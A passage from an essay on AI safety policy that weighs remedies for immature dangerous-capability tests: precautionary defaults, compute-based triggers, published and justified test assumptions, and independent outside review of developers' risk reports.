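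So far, no law seems to require any particular weak test. California and New York let developers choose their methods, and the EU's "state of the art" standard changes as the field does. The voluntary policies have been very easy to revise, perhaps too easy. Anthropic lists eight revisions to its own policy between October 2024 and July 2026. Critics have had more reason to complain about dropped commitments than about ones that stayed in place.

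But a poor practice can limit the law even if legislators don't write a specific test into it. Karnofsky reports from his policy discussions that legislators find it much easier to require what companies already do than what nobody does. They copied the practice of publishing a safety framework, but didn't add a duty to stop at a stated test result. No company had yet shown that it would honour such a duty when that required a great sacrifice.

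Hubinger has since said that people should put less weight on the original strategy, because he no longer expects governments to turn the policies into the kind of regulation it needed. This counts against his prediction, but it is only weak evidence that early adoption got in the way, since a political climate that favoured competition and growth would probably have blocked strict rules anyway.

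### What each remedy needs from the science

People who accept that the tests are immature have proposed several ways to act anyway. These proposals differ in how much the tests must be able to show and in what goes wrong when they can't show it.

| Remedy | What it needs from the science | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Act as if danger is present unless the developer can rule it out | A test good enough to clear harmless models | Almost every model counts as dangerous |
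| Use triggers based on computing power | A rough link between computing power and ability | The rule covers harmless large models and misses dangerous small ones |
| State and justify a test's assumptions | Evidence for each assumption | Developers can still publish the list, but can't justify it |
| Require outside review | Methods that reviewers can apply for themselves | Reviewers can catch bias but not what nobody knows how to measure |

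Treating models as dangerous protects people even when the tests are bad, but the burden grows as models improve. Suppose a regulator lets a company skip extra safeguards only if a model has at most a 5% chance of being dangerous. The illustrative test from earlier can show that a model meets this standard only if fewer than about 11% of all models are dangerous. Above that share, no test result is good enough, and every model needs the safeguards. Anthropic could do this for Claude Opus 4 because it had already built them. If the safeguards don't exist, the rule amounts to a ban, which is why defenders of conditional policies objected to strict versions of it.

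One reader of Mowshowitz's essay was happy to accept that result. When others asked whether critics could have written better criteria than Anthropic's, this reader answered that it wasn't the critics' job, and that developers have a duty not to build their technology if they can't explain why it won't kill everyone. The position is coherent, but better tests alone would not settle the disagreement, because people would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

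Companies don't always apply the precaution they describe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that developers often omit safety margins from their thresholds, although the EU's Code calls for them. Somebody also has to judge whether a company has ruled the danger out. Mowshowitz writes that even readers who trust Anthropic to judge its own arguments may not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to do the same. He concedes that a government could abuse an arbitrary veto over releases.

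Triggers based on the computing power used in training depend least on evaluators. A company can calculate the figure before training starts, and poor elicitation can't change it. But the link between that figure and danger keeps shifting, as developers find cheap ways to improve models after training and let them use more computing power while they work. A fixed threshold will therefore let through increasingly capable models. Regulators would have to lower it periodically, and they would need some evidence about capabilities to decide by how much.

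Barnett and Thiergart's proposal is aimed at the reasoning between a test score and a claim of safety. In *Declare and Justify*, they list three assumptions behind the claim that an existing model is safe:

- The evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the stand-in task would also fail the real one.
- The evaluators have drawn out the model's abilities adequately.

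Barnett and Thiergart add seven more assumptions for predictions about future models. Evaluators must assume, for example, that weaker warning abilities always come before the dangerous ones, and that the gap in computing power between the two is wide enough for a test to catch. As in their other paper, they are more hopeful about human misuse than about a model acting on its own. For misuse, they think developers might be able to justify the three assumptions about existing models. They also think nobody can currently rigorously defend the assumption about warning abilities or the one about the gap.

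Under the proposal, developers would publish their assumptions and justifications, unless publishing them would be dangerous, and outside experts would review them. Regulation could forbid further development if the justifications were inadequate. For high-risk systems, the experts would have to judge that the assumptions held with very high probability.

Anthropic originally set a sixfold safety buffer, then dropped it because the science couldn't support a precise figure. A reviewer applying Barnett and Thiergart's standard would presumably have rejected the figure at the start, and the company would have had to stop or find a better argument. Barnett and Thiergart call their proposal a practical way to increase transparency, but given their own account of the science, the strict version would probably have halted much frontier development in 2024.

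The duty to publish is far more modest and needs no scientific progress. It would be useful even by itself, because readers could see which assumptions a low score depended on. OpenAI gave readers this kind of information when it wrote that ARC Evals had not tested the final version of GPT-4. Regulators could require every developer to publish such assumptions now, and reserve the power to halt development for the assumptions that matter most.

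Outside review most directly addresses the pressure Karnofsky described, provided the reviewers are independent. Ziosi and colleagues describe earlier studies in which many "external" audits were partly internal. The developer chose and paid the auditor, set the scope and could sometimes veto unfavorable findings. Reviewers also need to examine more than a model's outputs, since testing those alone tends to miss risks, but deeper access creates security problems. Proposals for greater independence depend more on money and law than on better tests. They include pooled funding, auditors assigned in rotation by a regulator, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

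Anthropic's Version 3.0 required outside review of a risk report only if the company had significantly redacted the report and the model was "highly capable", which is a very high bar. Karnofsky defended requiring review only at this late stage by saying that it was high-stakes and untried. He also said that a conflict of interest would be hard to avoid, because many Anthropic employees share social circles with AI safety researchers and could become major donors to the non-profits best able to review the company. Williams and Freund answered that Anthropic could help new reviewers establish themselves by committing to work with them. In practice, Anthropic has sought more review than its policy required, including METR's 2026 reports.

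METR's reports show that reviewers can correct a company's reasoning without any new kind of test. Reviewers can do much less about missing evidence. In May 2025, an independent reviewer with full access might have been able to tell whether Anthropic's staff were judging Claude Opus 4 fairly. But the reviewer could not have said confidently whether the model would help a novice make a biological weapon, because the large laboratory trials had not finished.
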